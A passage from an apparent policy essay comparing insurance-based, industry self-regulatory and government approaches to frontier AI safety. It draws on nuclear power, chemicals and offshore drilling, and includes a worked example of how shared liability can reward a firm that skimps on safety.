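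The insurer's ownership also matters. Nearly all the best-known examples of insurers that improved safety are mutuals, whose customers pay for one another's mistakes and so have an interest in preventing them. An insurer with no competitors has more reason to invest in prevention, because no rival can take the customers it has made safer. Trout also wants clear and strict rules about who pays after an accident. Where the rules are unclear, an insurer may save more money by hiring good lawyers than by inspecting its customers. Some cyber insurers have helped clients hire lawyers who kept damaging information hidden.

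AI companies suit this kind of insurance in some ways, since there are few of them and the worst risks are rare disasters. But hardly any insurers would sell it to them now. Trout concludes from conversations with insurers that a few might cover a few hundred million dollars, for a premium of about 6–10% of that amount, and that the market would probably fail much above $500 million.

Trout therefore proposes a law that would require only the leading developers to carry at least about $2 billion of cover against specific catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure or an attack with a biological weapon. The law would bar them from meeting this requirement through a captive, an insurer that covers only the company that owns it, because the largest developers would otherwise insure themselves. The government would encourage the companies to form a mutual and threaten to set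 up a more expensive compulsory pool of insurers if they failed to.

The companies could also share the cost of any damage above their insurance, as reactor owners do through retrospective premiums. This might backfire, as an invented example shows. Six companies each have $2 billion of insurance, and the law makes them split the cost of any further damage equally. One of them saves $50 million a year by skimping on safety, which adds half a percentage point to its yearly chance of an accident that does $14 billion of damage. After such an accident, its insurance pays $2 billion and each of the six companies owes a retrospective premium of $2 billion. The added risk therefore raises the company's own expected premiums by only $10 million a year, which is less than it saves.

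| Arrangement | Yearly saving | Expected payment for accidents | Surcharge for skimping | Net result for the company that skimps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It pays the whole $12bn above its insurance | $50m | $60m | none | loses $10m |
| All six share the $12bn | $50m | $10m | none | gains $40m |
| All six share the $12bn, and the insurer charges it more | $50m | $10m | $60m | loses $20m |

If the companies only share the bill, skimping is profitable because the other five pay most of it. Skimping raises each of those five companies' expected costs by $10 million a year, so they have a reason to intervene, but the law gives them no way to. The surcharge in the last row covers the $10 million a year the insurer expects to pay out and the $50 million the five expect to owe. If the insurer charged only for its own expected loss, the surcharge would be $10 million and skimping would still bring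 in $30 million.

(The first row assumes that the company can find $12 billion. If it could lose only $5 billion before going bankrupt, its expected payment would be $25 million, and skimping would pay even without any sharing. Victims would also go short, which is the best argument for making the others contribute.)

Congress added retrospective premiums to the nuclear liability system in 1975, but Trout notes that utilities did not set up an effective body to police themselves until after Three Mile Island. The prospect of having to share the bill for an accident was apparently too remote. Annual premiums that rise after a poor inspection are much harder to ignore.

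But the less often an insurer notices skimping, the larger the surcharge has to be. In the example, it must be more than $40 million if the insurer always notices, and more than $80 million if it notices half the time. Schwarcz and Wolff, whose work on cyber insurance Trout discusses, doubt that insurers could tell how risky one AI company is compared with another. Trout answers that insurers could still charge by the size of a company's operations and refuse to cover companies without basic protections, as cyber insurers do with customers whose staff log in with only a password. That would set a minimum standard, but a company could meet it and still be well behind its peers.

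Some of the worst possible harms from AI involve a criminal or terrorist deliberately misusing a model, and Trout concedes that insurers find it harder to prevent losses when somebody is trying to cause them. Insurers have also done badly with dangers they had not foreseen, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001.

Companies could be required to insure one another, and a mutual with good inspectors and the right to refuse cover might be the closest AI could come to INPO's power. If the law required cover, a company that the mutual turned away would have to improve or stop operating. But the mutual's owners would be that company's competitors and might be too willing to turn it away, so a neutral party would have to hear appeals. The mutual might also fail to use its right to punish, as NEIL's apparent silence over Peach Bottom suggests.

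### Who would stand behind an industry body?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close a reactor. The chemical industry's regulators had no part in enforcing its Responsible Care program. The offshore drilling regulator requires audits but doesn't require companies to join the Center for Offshore Safety.

Frontier AI companies have duties under some state laws, but no federal agency licenses their models the way the NRC licenses reactors. President Trump seems unlikely to create one. According to Fortune, he rejected calls for regulation in September and has described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy".

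This could change after a disaster. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that American drug companies did not need approval to sell a medicine until after a toxic one killed more than 100 people in 1937. Aviation was a partial exception. Its leaders supported a federal safety law in 1926 because they believed aircraft could not reach their commercial potential without one, although a crash over the Grand Canyon in 1956 led to much stricter standards. Some AI leaders also want federal rules, but they need them less because people are already buying their products.

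Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, are more hopeful about voluntary programmes. They draw four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power, and use them to make five recommendations for AI industry bodies such as the Forum and two for national regulators. They mainly advise using voluntary programmes to apply companies' own expertise and resources to new risks, without overburdening the companies.

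INPO's record supports the part about expertise. The River Bend plant solved its control problems with help from a rival's manager, and no regulator could have offered the same experience. But aviation and nuclear power, where voluntary programmes are thought to have worked, both have powerful regulators. Chemical and oil companies also had plenty of expertise and money, yet Responsible Care's members did not cut pollution faster than other companies, and the Center for Offshore Safety still can't make a laggard join. It is therefore important that Simpson and colleagues address regulators as well as industry bodies, because frontier AI already has the Forum but does not yet have a powerful regulator.

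*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, compares four ways to improve security at AI companies. It covers protecting models from theft and misuse, which is only part of safety. It rates them based on seven American systems for enforcing security standards, including ones for nuclear power and chemicals, and on interviews with experts.

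| Model | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government sets and enforces standards | High | High | Heavy |
| Companies need approval to sell to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| An industry consortium certifies companies | Medium to low | Medium to low | Light |
| Companies regulate themselves with government help | Low | Low | Light |

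In the consortium model, a company joins voluntarily but must then obey the rules. It registers its model, assesses itself and undergoes an outside audit. A committee reviews the result, and the consortium lists certified companies in a public register. Members must report incidents and undergo regular scans for weaknesses. If a member falls short, the consortium can demand a plan to correct the problem, suspend or withdraw the certificate, and tell the public.

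The proposed AI consortium looks a lot like Responsible Care since 2005, with some improvements. The scans would test a company's defences directly, whereas chemical auditors mostly check procedures. The consortium would also name companies that broke the rules, which the chemical association has been reluctant to do. But the studies of chemical certification found no discernible effect on accidents or emissions, and a company that disliked the consortium's rules could stay out. The low rating that Mitch and colleagues gave for likely compliance therefore seems fair, and may even be too high.

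Chemical distributors took the threat of expulsion seriously because they could lose their suppliers. The federal government could make an AI certificate similarly valuable by combining two of RAND's models and buying only from certified companies, so that a company that lost its certificate would also lose its federal contracts. Cloud providers or big business customers could add to the pressure, if each decided independently. But losing the certificate would have little effect on a company with few government customers, or on a foreign open-weight developer that gives its models away.

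Only the first of RAND's models would be mandatory for every high-risk developer. It would also make an industry body more useful, because the body could handle inspection and advice while the government dealt with companies that refused to cooperate. Trout worries that if a private system succeeded, the government might decide it didn't need its own expertise. The NRC's recent cuts to its inspections suggest that this can happen even to an established regulator.

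### The six conditions compared

| Condition | Nuclear power | Chemicals | Offshore oil | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm's accident damages the others | Yes | Mainly their reputation | Yes, after Deepwater Horizon | Probably after a catastrophe, but rivals may gain from a smaller failure |
| Few and similar firms | Yes | No | No | Few in the United States, but foreign and open-weight developers are largely out of reach |
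| Little direct competition | Yes | No | No | No, and antitrust law makes joint penalties risky |
| Peers can inspect and grade safety | Yes | Audits since 2005, but no grades | Audits, but no grades | Partly, if companies let inspectors in |
| A sanction the laggard cannot avoid | Yes, through insurance and the NRC | No | No | No, though compulsory mutual insurance could provide one |
| A regulator behind the industry body | Yes | Regulators exist but don't enforce the programme | The regulator requires audits but not membership | No federal licensing agency, only some state laws |
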